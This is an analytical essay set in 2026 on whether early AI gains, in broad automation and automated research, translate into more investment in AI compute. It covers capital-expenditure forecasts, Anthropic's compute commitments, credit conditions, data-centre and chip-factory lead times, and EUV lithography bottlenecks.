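Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 Epoch AI essay, that automating ordinary work across the economy would be worth much more than automating research, because research has historically accounted for only a modest part of economic growth. They also pointed out that researchers do much more than abstract reasoning. AI that could replace them completely would need such a wide range of skills that it could do most other jobs too.

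If they are right, investors should value chips mainly for the ordinary work that AI will do on them, and the research speedup matters only to the extent that it makes such AI arrive sooner. Their second point applies less to partial automation. AI can write a researcher's code without being able to do the researcher's whole job, and even a modest speedup can bring broader abilities some months sooner. But the point does weaken the hope that full research automation will arrive early and alert investors to everything that is coming.

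### Signs that the gains are broad

The best evidence against the narrow scenario comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often people judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The projects include design, architecture and video work, which can't be graded automatically. The best agent in 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

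The models were clearly improving at more than optimisation and code. But Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both got only about 21% in the same results, so just one model had reached the higher level. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs because they have a written brief and a definite end, and the freelancer rarely has to know the client's colleagues or remember what happened last year.

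A success rate of 41% can be worth much more to a customer than one of 21%. Imagine a project that a freelancer would do for $500. An AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $100. A client who tries AI first spends $120 and still has to pay the freelancer whenever the attempt fails:

| Success rate | Average cost per project | Compared with hiring the freelancer directly |
|---|---|---|
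| 2.5% | $607.50 | 21.5% more |
| 21% | $515 | 3% more |
| 41.3% | $413.50 | 17% less |

With these invented prices, AI becomes worth buying at a success rate of 24%. Models can improve for years below that rate without bringing in any revenue from such clients, and then sales to them can grow large within a few months. Broad gains could therefore raise the return on compute suddenly, and past revenue may be a poor guide to that return.

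Nothing of the kind has yet appeared in adoption figures outside software. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of executives, most of whom had seen no effect from AI over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years but output by only 0.8%, which implies that they planned to use some of the gain to employ slightly fewer people.

If the whole world gained 0.8%, that would be worth a little under $1 trillion a year. Even if AI companies collected all of it, it would cover less than half of the $2 trillion in chip purchases projected for 2030. The executives may be too pessimistic, since most of the three years they looked back on came before the agents that produced Anthropic's 2026 revenue. Booming sales are also consistent with flat productivity. Even at an annual rate of $68 billion, Anthropic's revenue is less than 0.1% of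 world output, far too little to show up in most firms' accounts.

The Remote Labor Index suggests that customers outside software will have more reason to buy AI, so extra chips could earn more. It is unclear how much automated research contributed to the index's rise, because developers also had more compute and better data than the year before. If AI's help made AI progress 1.18 times as fast, the index would have reached 41.3% about two months later without that help.

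## Whether investors respond with more capital

Companies have raised their spending on AI infrastructure much faster than forecasters expected, which fits the third premise. But rising prices account for part of the increase. More of the money also comes from lenders, who get no extra return if AI does better than expected.

### Forecasts that kept rising

The market research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine large cloud companies will make $957 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). Five of the companies are American (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). The totals cover buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so they are much larger than the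 $196 billion that buyers spent on AI chips in 2025.

The premise requires investors to provide more capital than they otherwise would have, and TrendForce's older forecasts offer a rough baseline. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (October 2025) covered eight companies, and its *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (May 2026) also covered ByteDance.

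| Date of forecast | Capital expenditure expected for 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Just over $520 billion |
| May 2026 | $830 billion |
| August 2026 | About $920 billion (calculated from growth of 98%) |
| October 2026 | $957 billion |

The forecast rose by about $437 billion in a year, or 84%, and ByteDance explains only a small part of that.

Higher prices explain more. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), memory chips will make up 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce expected contract prices for server memory to rise by about 270% in 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025. If the average memory price in 2026 is twice what TrendForce assumed in October 2025, price rises would account for about $225 billion of the $437 billion.

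The effect is larger in 2027. In August, TrendForce expected total spending to grow by 50% that year. With memory's share rising from 47% to 68%, spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. TrendForce has since raised its growth forecast to 60%, a change it linked to costlier servers, component shortages and advance payments to suppliers.

Companies are still buying more machines. TrendForce expects shipments of AI servers to grow by almost 36% in 2027 and revenue from them to grow by more than 90%, so the average server would cost about 1.4 times as much. Part of that higher price pays for better chips. If the performance of each server rises 1.6-fold, as that of chips in leading supercomputers has each year, the compute that companies buy would grow about 2.2-fold. That is a little below the recent trend of 2.5-fold, in a year when spending grows 1.6-fold. Dell doubled its revenue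 from AI servers in the year to July 2026, mainly by selling more units.

### Anthropic's compute contracts

Anthropic's rush to secure compute is the clearest case of demand leading to investment. The company signed $517 billion of deals with SpaceX, Google and others in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The article attributes the rush to unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

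Anthropic's sales in 2026 exceeded its plans, and it ordered more compute. This rules out the explanation that it had foreseen the demand, in which case it could have ordered the compute earlier and the 2026 sales would have changed nothing. The deals support the idea that early gains increase investment through sales of coding tools much more than the idea that they do so through faster research.

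Anthropic's prospectus lists about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. EconoTimes reports how much is due by certain dates, and the yearly averages can be calculated from those amounts.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
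| After 2030, mostly by 2045 | $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or about $25 billion at an annual rate. Its commitments for the following 12 months are nearly three times that rate. Annual commitments then grow more slowly and, at least on average, drop after 2030. Anthropic has had little reason yet to sign contracts for the 2030s, so the drop doesn't mean that it plans to cut back. The contracts show that some spending will continue after 2030, but not that it will keep growing.

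Commitments are promises to pay later, and Anthropic may not have to pay all of them. When its total stood at $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Other contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic has to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppliers can borrow against these contracts to build data centres, which helps turn a laboratory's sales into spending on chips. Adding Anthropic's commitments to the cloud companies' capital expenditure would therefore count many of the same chips twice.

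Some of the money also goes back to the investors that supplied it. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) explains. When Anthropic uses Google's investment to rent Google's chips, the money returns to Google as revenue. The contract pays for real chips, but its size reflects Google's confidence in Anthropic as well as what Anthropic's customers will pay.

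### How much revenue would pay for them

The Financial Times calculated how much Anthropic would have to sell each year to justify its commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) gives the steps, as Mint reported them:

1. The commitments count as roughly $1 trillion of invested capital.
2. A 20% return on that capital is $200 billion a year after tax.
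3. At a tax rate of 17%, Anthropic needs an operating profit of about $241 billion.
4. If it keeps 40% of its revenue as operating profit, it needs revenue of about $602 billion.

That is nearly nine times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The result is proportional to the return investors demand, so a 10% return would require about $301 billion.

The calculation probably sets the bar too high. It treats the whole sum as if Anthropic had invested it at once, although about half falls due after 2030. It also counts compute twice, because chip rent is a running cost that is already deducted in a 40% operating margin, and the calculation includes a 20% return on the same payments.

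A simpler test is to compare each year's payments with that year's revenue. Anthropic spent 57% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. At the same ratio, the $117 billion a year due from late 2027 to 2030 would require about $205 billion of annual revenue. To lower that share to 40%, Anthropic would need about $290 billion. To reach $205 billion by the middle of that period, its revenue would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year, far more slowly than it grew in 2026. New contracts would increase the revenue it needs.

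The next 12 months are riskier. The $70.7 billion due for compute is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so if sales stopped growing, compute payments would use up all its revenue before salaries or any other expenses. Its share sale gives it some protection. The company aimed to raise up to $64.4 billion, plus $26 billion from large investors who committed in advance, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026).

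### Where the cash comes from

Goldman Sachs tried in June 2026 to estimate how high the big cloud companies' spending could go, as Long Yue (龙玥) reported in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Most analysts then expected about $920 billion in 2027. Goldman's central forecast was $1.1 trillion, assuming that extra investment in AI infrastructure would reach 2% to 3% of GDP, as in the booms that built the railways and the car industry. Its most optimistic figure, $1.4 trillion, is close to a direct estimate of a spending ceiling, because it adds the cash that the companies generate to the amount they could borrow in the market for highly rated bonds.

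Two months later, the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings expected six companies to spend more than $1.3 trillion in 2027 (*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, 2026). The six are the American companies on TrendForce's list plus SpaceX. Goldman may have counted a different group of companies, but forecasts were clearly approaching the level it had treated as an extreme.

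S&P expects all six to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. Free operating cash flow is the cash a company earns from its business minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Big technology companies paid for most of the earlier growth in AI compute from their own profits, but now they can expand further only if outsiders provide the money.

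So far lenders have agreed to provide the money. The big American cloud companies issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025, according to FI Desk's *Ratings & Analysis*. They have also signed leases, formed joint ventures and guaranteed other companies' borrowing. Some of these obligations don't appear in published accounts. In October, S&P's Mark Habib said the companies may owe more than the public can see, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

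By then borrowing terms were getting worse. Bonds issued by AI infrastructure companies had been losing value for several weeks, the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社) reported in *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债* (2026). When bond prices fall, new borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating in July to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, because of its heavy AI spending and uncertain path to profit. Another cut would make Oracle's bonds "junk", which many funds aren't allowed to buy. Amazon could lose its AA rating around 2027 if its profits don't rise or its spending doesn't slow, Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) reported in *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*.

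S&P's models generally show revenue accelerating in 2028 while growth in capital expenditure slows. S&P also expects the six companies to spend more than $7 trillion on AI from 2025 to 2030. If they spend about $0.4 trillion in 2025, $0.8 trillion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, a total of $7 trillion would leave $4.5 trillion for the last three years. Spending would then grow by only about 7% a year after 2027. With a total of $8 trillion, it would grow by about 18% a year.

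Spending must grow about 70% a year to keep compute purchases on trend. S&P's projections therefore imply that saturation will arrive around 2028, and the companies' credit ratings depend on something like that happening. If spending kept growing at the old pace, cash flow would stay negative for longer and ratings would come under pressure, unless revenue also beat S&P's expectations. However, S&P's forecasts have been too low before. FI Desk reports that an earlier one had spending by the five largest cloud companies reaching $1 trillion only in 2029.

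### Shareholders and lenders

In July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its 2026 spending forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Its shares fell by more than 2% in late trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). Earnings per share were also slightly below forecasts, so the higher spending may not have caused the fall. Google's cloud revenue had grown by 64% in a year, and the company had a $514 billion order backlog. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips, rose by 4% and 5% after Alphabet said it would use more capacity from other providers. Investors seemed enthusiastic about demand for AI computing but less sure that Alphabet would profit from meeting it.

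Investor demand for Anthropic's shares was stronger. The company had aimed for a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion. It sold its shares at $83 each, and Singh (2026) described it in *Anthropic* as a $1.5 trillion company.

Shareholders and lenders have good reason to react differently to the same news. A shareholder's gain has no upper limit, so even a small chance of enormous profits can justify buying. A lender gets back at most the loan plus interest, so it cares mostly about the risk of not being repaid. Suppose automated research doubles the chance that an AI company becomes ten times as valuable but leaves its risk of bankruptcy unchanged. Its shares would rise, but lenders would have no reason to lend it more. Gains from automated research will therefore attract less capital as companies rely more on debt, unless those gains also make repayment more certain.

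### Whether prices already include the gains

One objection to the third premise is that share prices may already reflect the gains, in which case good news brings in no extra money.

Valuations assume so much future revenue and profit that a good year could still disappoint shareholders. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50% to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. To reach that revenue, Anthropic would have to grow 1.5- to 1.6-fold a year from the third quarter of 2026. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the company's value, a $1.5 trillion valuation would require about $535–700 billion, or growth of 1.7- to 1.8-fold a year. PitchBook also calculated that a gross margin below 35% would cut the company's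 fair value by 70% to 81%.

Investors can have high expectations and still underestimate what happens. The best evidence is from 2026, when capital expenditure far exceeded the forecasts made in late 2025, and demand surprised even Anthropic, which knew more about its tools than any outside investor.

Interest rates also suggest that markets haven't priced in the most dramatic outcomes. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so either expectation should push rates up. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued on this basis that inflation-adjusted long-term rates were too low for markets to be expecting either outcome within the next few decades. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later studied bond markets around the releases of major AI models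 in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates tended to fall after a release, whereas greater confidence in explosive growth should raise them. Both studies predate the agents that produced the revenue of 2026.

High share prices and low interest rates are compatible. Investors may expect a few companies to earn very large profits without making the average household much richer.

If markets came to expect explosive growth, interest rates would rise, and that would hold back investment. Each additional percentage point of interest on $1 trillion of debt costs $10 billion a year. Early gains could therefore make investors more willing to fund AI while making the funding more expensive.

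The planner in Epoch AI's GATE model would have invested $25 trillion in 2025, far more than real investors did. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, tried to explain the gap. One possibility is that companies capture only part of the value of their research, but including this in the model barely changed the planner's initial investment. That investment fell much more, from 24% of world output to about 15%, when they added an even chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. They also mentioned regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, the cost of robots, and investors' habits of copying one another and expecting life to go on as normal. They couldn't identify the main cause, and they accepted that investors may see flaws in the model.

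The effect of doubt in GATE gives some support to the argument that early gains would draw in more investment. If those gains convinced the model's planner that AI could automate everything, its investment would rise from 15% back to 24% of output. That is a 1.6-fold rise, close to the increase of about 1.7-fold needed to postpone saturation by a year. GATE's figures are so far above real spending that the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows how a change in belief alone could matter.

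### The value of waiting

Economists have another reason to expect a weak response. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* explains that a company that can't undo an investment may do better to wait for more information, even when investing now looks profitable. Good news about AI may therefore raise expected profits without leading companies to build sooner.

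Suppose a data centre costs a company $10 billion to build. It will be worth $16 billion if demand is strong and $6 billion if demand is weak, and the company will know which in a year. If the company waits, it builds only if demand is strong, but it values profits that come a year later at about 9% less. The table gives the expected profit in billions of dollars. In the last column, rivals take $2 billion of the value while the company waits.

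| Chance of strong demand | Build now | Wait, without rivals | Wait, with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.3 |

If a successful year for AI agents raised the chance of strong demand from 50% to 70%, the expected profit from building now would triple. A company without rivals would still do better to wait until the chance reached 88%. If the company had rivals, that threshold would fall to 63%, so it would build at 70%.

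The leading AI companies are much closer to the second case. Anthropic usually orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so a company that waited for certainty would be short of chips while its competitors served its customers. Companies can keep some flexibility. Anthropic has the right to terminate some of its contracts, and Alphabet agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month while it builds more of its own capacity. These arrangements let a company respond quickly to demand without committing for decades, but someone still has to own the chips and bear the risk.

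### What happened to the telecoms companies

Investors can also withdraw capital quickly. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre. Some in the industry claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Lenders lost confidence after 2000, and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002. The industry's investment roughly halved within a few years, even though internet traffic kept growing.

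Real and growing demand for AI may therefore not be enough to keep investment up. If revenue doubles when investors had counted on it tripling, companies can be left unable to service their debts. Warning signs appeared in mid-2026. Long describes a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that Uber had used up a year's AI budget in one quarter. When presenting their first-quarter results, about 54% of companies mentioned AI and productivity, but only 2% put a figure on what AI had added to their profits.

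AI differs from telecoms in two reassuring ways. Much of the fibre laid in the telecoms boom went unused, whereas AI chips are still in short supply. The largest buyers of chips also have profitable businesses in advertising, software and online shopping, so a bad year for AI is unlikely to bankrupt them. But AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, while fibre laid in 1999 was still useful years later, so a pause in AI spending would leave less for a recovery to build on.

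The companies also depend on one another more than their separate balance sheets show. S&P warned that linked financing could amplify a shock, because a default by one company would hurt those that had lent to it, guaranteed its assets or were waiting for it to pay. If Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, Google could lose a customer and much of the value of its stake in Anthropic at the same time.

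Take-or-pay contracts would delay the damage, since laboratories would have to keep paying for a while. But if spending did halve, as it did in telecoms, it would take about 16 months to recover at a growth rate of 1.7-fold a year. In the earlier example, a research speedup of 1.35 delayed saturation by only 11 months. One crash could therefore cancel the benefit of several years of faster research.

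### How much of the spending automated research explains

Nobody has measured how much of this investment happened because AI sped up AI research. The companies publish total capital expenditure, which combines chips for research with chips for customers, advertising and ordinary cloud services. S&P found that none of the six largest spenders had published its return on AI investment. According to Bao, S&P suggested that the return may be hard to calculate or that companies may prefer not to disclose it. A company that hasn't published its overall return on AI is unlikely to reveal how much of it came from faster research.

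Several changes that could have raised spending also happened together in 2026. Models improved, laboratories used them more in their own research, sales of coding agents grew rapidly, memory prices rose, and companies feared falling behind. A simple correlation between research speed and investment is therefore weak evidence that faster research led to more investment.

On the earlier estimate, faster research may have raised Anthropic's revenue by between 15% and a third, which would make the speedup responsible for about 13% to 25% of total revenue. If compute deals grow in proportion to revenue, the speedup accounts for roughly $70–130 billion of the $517 billion. The figure could be much lower if the deals depended mainly on coding sales that Anthropic would also have made with older models. It could be higher if Anthropic or its suppliers made the deals because they expected research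 to be fully automated later.

The most useful data for narrowing this range would be each laboratory's compute contracts, with their signing dates and the share intended for research. If faster researchers are driving purchases, research compute should rise soon after internal use of agents does, even in months when sales are flat. Compute for serving users should rise first if customers are driving purchases.

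Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so researchers could also measure how they and its suppliers' bonds move when news about research speed comes out without a product launch. They could then compare that with the reaction to sales figures. An assessment like METR's in November would be suitable if it surprised investors. Economists could ask finance directors, before the results are known, how much they would change next year's compute budget if their researchers became 1.5 times as productive, and then check what they did.

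## How long money takes to become working chips

Investment in compute produces working chips only after companies build data centres, connect them to power and make the chips. A large enough expansion also requires new chip factories. The argument's fourth premise is that all this can happen soon enough to keep compute growing past 2030.

### Lead times at different scales

Epoch AI published estimates of these delays in September 2025. The table shows what a laboratory needs at each level of investment in compute. The last column gives the latest date for a decision, counted back from mid-2030.

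| What the laboratory needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time | Latest decision for use by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero | Mid-2030 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year | End of 2029 |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
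| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | Mid-2028 |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |

Larger orders take longer to fill because they can require more chips, buildings or factories than already exist. A small laboratory can rent spare chips within days, but one that wants hundreds of thousands of chips often needs a new building. A laboratory spending $300 billion may need more chips than existing factories can make. On these estimates, companies had to commit to a new factory by mid-2026 for it to supply chips in mid-2030.

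Epoch AI's rule that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times comes from these figures. In September 2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The trend pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

The rule alone doesn't produce a five-year delay, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases. In Epoch AI's forecast, the delays accumulate because investors wait to see what each expansion earns before paying for the next, so a late expansion delays the next one further.

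Epoch AI was unsure how strong the effect is. It also gave a figure of eight months per tenfold increase and thought four months plausible. Builders sometimes beat normal schedules. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

### The forecast after one year

The slowdown had not reached the largest laboratories a year later. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, and 2.2-fold growth would have raised that to about $29 billion by mid-2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chip rental prices had risen by about 30%, so $50 billion would buy what about $38 billion had bought at the old prices, which is still more than $29 billion.

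Investors didn't wait for returns the way Epoch AI had expected, and Anthropic signed contracts that run well past 2030. Laboratories also avoided the building delay by taking over existing capacity. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This gave Anthropic more compute almost immediately but didn't increase the world's total.

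AI laboratories can't grow faster than the industry for long. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. Once they have no more capacity to rent from other companies, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Fourfold growth would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

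### From a good year in 2026 to new chips

Suppose investors see convincing gains from AI in 2026 and place orders in early 2027. Given Epoch AI's lead times, a very large data centre would open in 2029 at the earliest, and a new chip factory would start supplying it in 2031 or 2032. Until then, the data centre would have to get its chips from factories that others had already decided to build. Its owner could outbid other buyers for those chips, but the world would get few extra ones.

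Recent schedules are faster than this. In October 2026, TSMC announced another factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometre chips, the generation that most new AI processors use. According to Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, the company plans to start production there in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, though TSMC may have started preparing the factory before announcing it.

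SemiWiki reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a new factory takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years after production starts to reach full output. If the Tainan factory ramps up at that pace, it will reach full output between 2029 and mid-2030. If TSMC approved a similar factory in early 2027, it might reach full output by late 2030. Good news in 2027 could therefore still lead to some additional chips by the end of the decade, but by 2029 it would be too late for that.

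Chipmakers responding to demand in 2026 have already made some of the decisions that growth in 2030 requires. In September, TSMC was building 13 factories in Taiwan and five or six abroad, and its forecast of how much equipment it would buy had nearly doubled in six months, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because higher demand for AI changed TSMC's construction plans within months.

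### The lithography machines

New factories are useless without machines to fill them. The scarcest are the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which work on silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In March 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculated how many of them a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Rubin chips requires:

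1. A gigawatt of chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre processors, 6,000 wafers of an older type and 170,000 wafers of memory.
2. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year.
4. Producing a gigawatt of chips each year therefore takes about three and a half machines.

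Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion. He expected the world to have about 700 machines by the end of the decade. If they made only AI chips, they could make enough for 200 gigawatts of capacity a year, but they are also needed to make chips for phones and computers.

ASML could make about 70 EUV machines a year at the time, and he thought it would reach only a little over 100 by 2030 even if it expanded aggressively. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company has since planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If those increases apply to EUV machines, output would reach about 118 a year in 2028, more than he forecast for 2030. ASML said even this would not fully meet demand. Its customers were already eager to secure orders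 for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

ASML can't expand much faster, because its machines contain parts that very few people can make. The German company Carl Zeiss supplies about 18 precisely curved mirrors for each machine, and Dylan Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand of its employees make them. ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 suppliers, which tend to plan for somewhat less growth than their customers ask for, because earlier booms ended badly.

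The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel doubted in an August interview that a bottleneck so cheap to fix could last. By his estimate, $6 billion spent on chip factories could eventually lead to more than $1 trillion of AI revenue, so somebody should be willing to pay for more mirrors. Dylan Patel (no relation), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, agreed that giving Zeiss $10 billion would make a difference, but he didn't expect anyone to do it within three years. He did say that Zeiss, which earlier in the year hadn't believed it would need enough mirrors for 100 machines a year, believed it by August.

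### When extra money raises prices

If suppliers can't make more chips, buyers with more money bid up the price of the ones that exist. How much of the money goes into higher prices depends on the elasticity of supply (how strongly output responds to price). If spending grows by a factor S and the elasticity is *e*, then:

growth in chips bought = S<sup>*e* / (1 + *e*)</sup>

The table applies this to a 1.7-fold rise in spending, roughly the increase needed to keep compute purchases on trend for a year. It leaves out improvements in the chips.

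| Elasticity of supply | Rise in price | Rise in chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 1.70× | None |
| 0.25 | 1.53× | 1.11× |
| 1 | 1.30× | 1.30× |
| 4 | 1.11× | 1.53× |

The supply of AI chips probably responds little to demand within a single year and more over five years, when new factories can open. The same extra money therefore buys far more compute if suppliers can anticipate it.

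Prices in 2026 are consistent with a low elasticity. Dwarkesh Patel reports in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that by August, the price of renting AI chips at short notice was more than 40% above its February low. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX about $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the short-notice price. In TrendForce's forecast for AI servers, reported by EconoTimes, higher prices per server account for slightly more than half of the revenue growth in 2027, measured on a logarithmic scale, though the servers are also better.

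Success in automating work could make this worse. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that if AI could do a software engineer's job on a single H100, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year, or 15 times the August price. Investors would then have a strong reason to buy more chips, but in the short run they would mostly bid against one another.

TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would supply about 35 to 38 gigawatts a year if every wafer went to AI. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 50 gigawatts in 2027. Older production lines can make some of those chips, but reaching 50 gigawatts will require more 3-nanometre capacity at TSMC.

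TechNode's supply-chain sources expected TSMC to charge up to 15% more for 3-nanometre production in the second half of the year. But *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'* (Morales, 2026) reports that Wei told shareholders he would keep prices stable. ASML has also avoided raising prices faster than its machines improve, according to Dylan Patel. When such companies charge less than buyers would pay, they have to ration what they make. Chip designers and memory makers further along the chain collect much of the extra money, which doesn't automatically reach the companies that need to expand.

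Higher prices do help AI companies take factory capacity from other products. Dwarkesh Patel splits the recent threefold yearly growth in compute into three factors:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (capacity taken from other products) ≈ 3.0

He expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre production to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, which leaves little room for further increases. Without a rising share, growth falls to about 1.7-fold a year. Extra money could increase the contribution from new factories, but he expects the supply of EUV machines to limit it through at least 2030.

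He also mentioned, as a reason for doubt, the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1980 bet with the economist Julian Simon that the prices of several metals would rise over the next decade. Ehrlich lost because producers and users adapted to scarcity. Dwarkesh Patel thinks compute is harder to expand or replace than metals were. That is probably true for the next few years, but less convincing further into the 2030s.

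### Growth to 2031

In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, growth in AI compute falls from 3.4-fold a year in the past to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. The world's AI data centres would then have a capacity of about 370 gigawatts, up from about 30 at the start of 2026.

The first part of that fall may be exaggerated. The figure of 3.4 closely matches Epoch AI's estimate for computing power, but the forecast is in gigawatts, which grow more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt. The final figure also partly reflects the method. An earlier Europe 2031 draft took the AI Futures Project's forecast of 300 gigawatts in 2030 and extended it by a year with a logistic curve, which flattens by design. This gave 373 gigawatts, a 1.24-fold increase.

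As a rough check, Dylan Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. The table adds these to Europe 2031's starting figure, then uses Europe 2031's forecast for later years.

| End of year | Capacity in gigawatts | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | |
| 2026 | 60 | 2.0× |
| 2027 | 110 | 1.8× |
| 2028 | 180 | 1.6× |
| 2030 | 300 | 1.3× |
| 2031 | 373 | 1.24× |

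Companies would add about 60 gigawatts in both 2029 and 2030 and about 73 in 2031, so yearly additions would stay near their 2028 level. Performance per watt in leading supercomputers has improved about 1.26-fold a year. If that continues, computing power would still grow about 1.6-fold in 2031, close to the rate at which it would grow after saturation.

Enverus, an energy data company, is much more pessimistic. Its central forecast is that the industry will produce 25 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Dylan Patel's estimate for 2026 is already above 25 gigawatts. Enverus also expects AI to use about 30% of the world's EUV capacity in 2030. By Patel's count of EUV machines, that share would be enough to make 60 gigawatts of chips a year, so he and Enverus must disagree about how many machines there will be, how much lithography a gigawatt needs or how to count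 a gigawatt.

### Power and packaging

Chips have replaced electricity as the main constraint for now. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes cloud companies that would spend more if they could get enough processors and memory. Advanced packaging, which held back supply in 2025, should become slightly easier to get by 2027, according to a TrendForce forecast published by I-Connect007. TSMC plans to expand its packaging capacity more than 60% by then.

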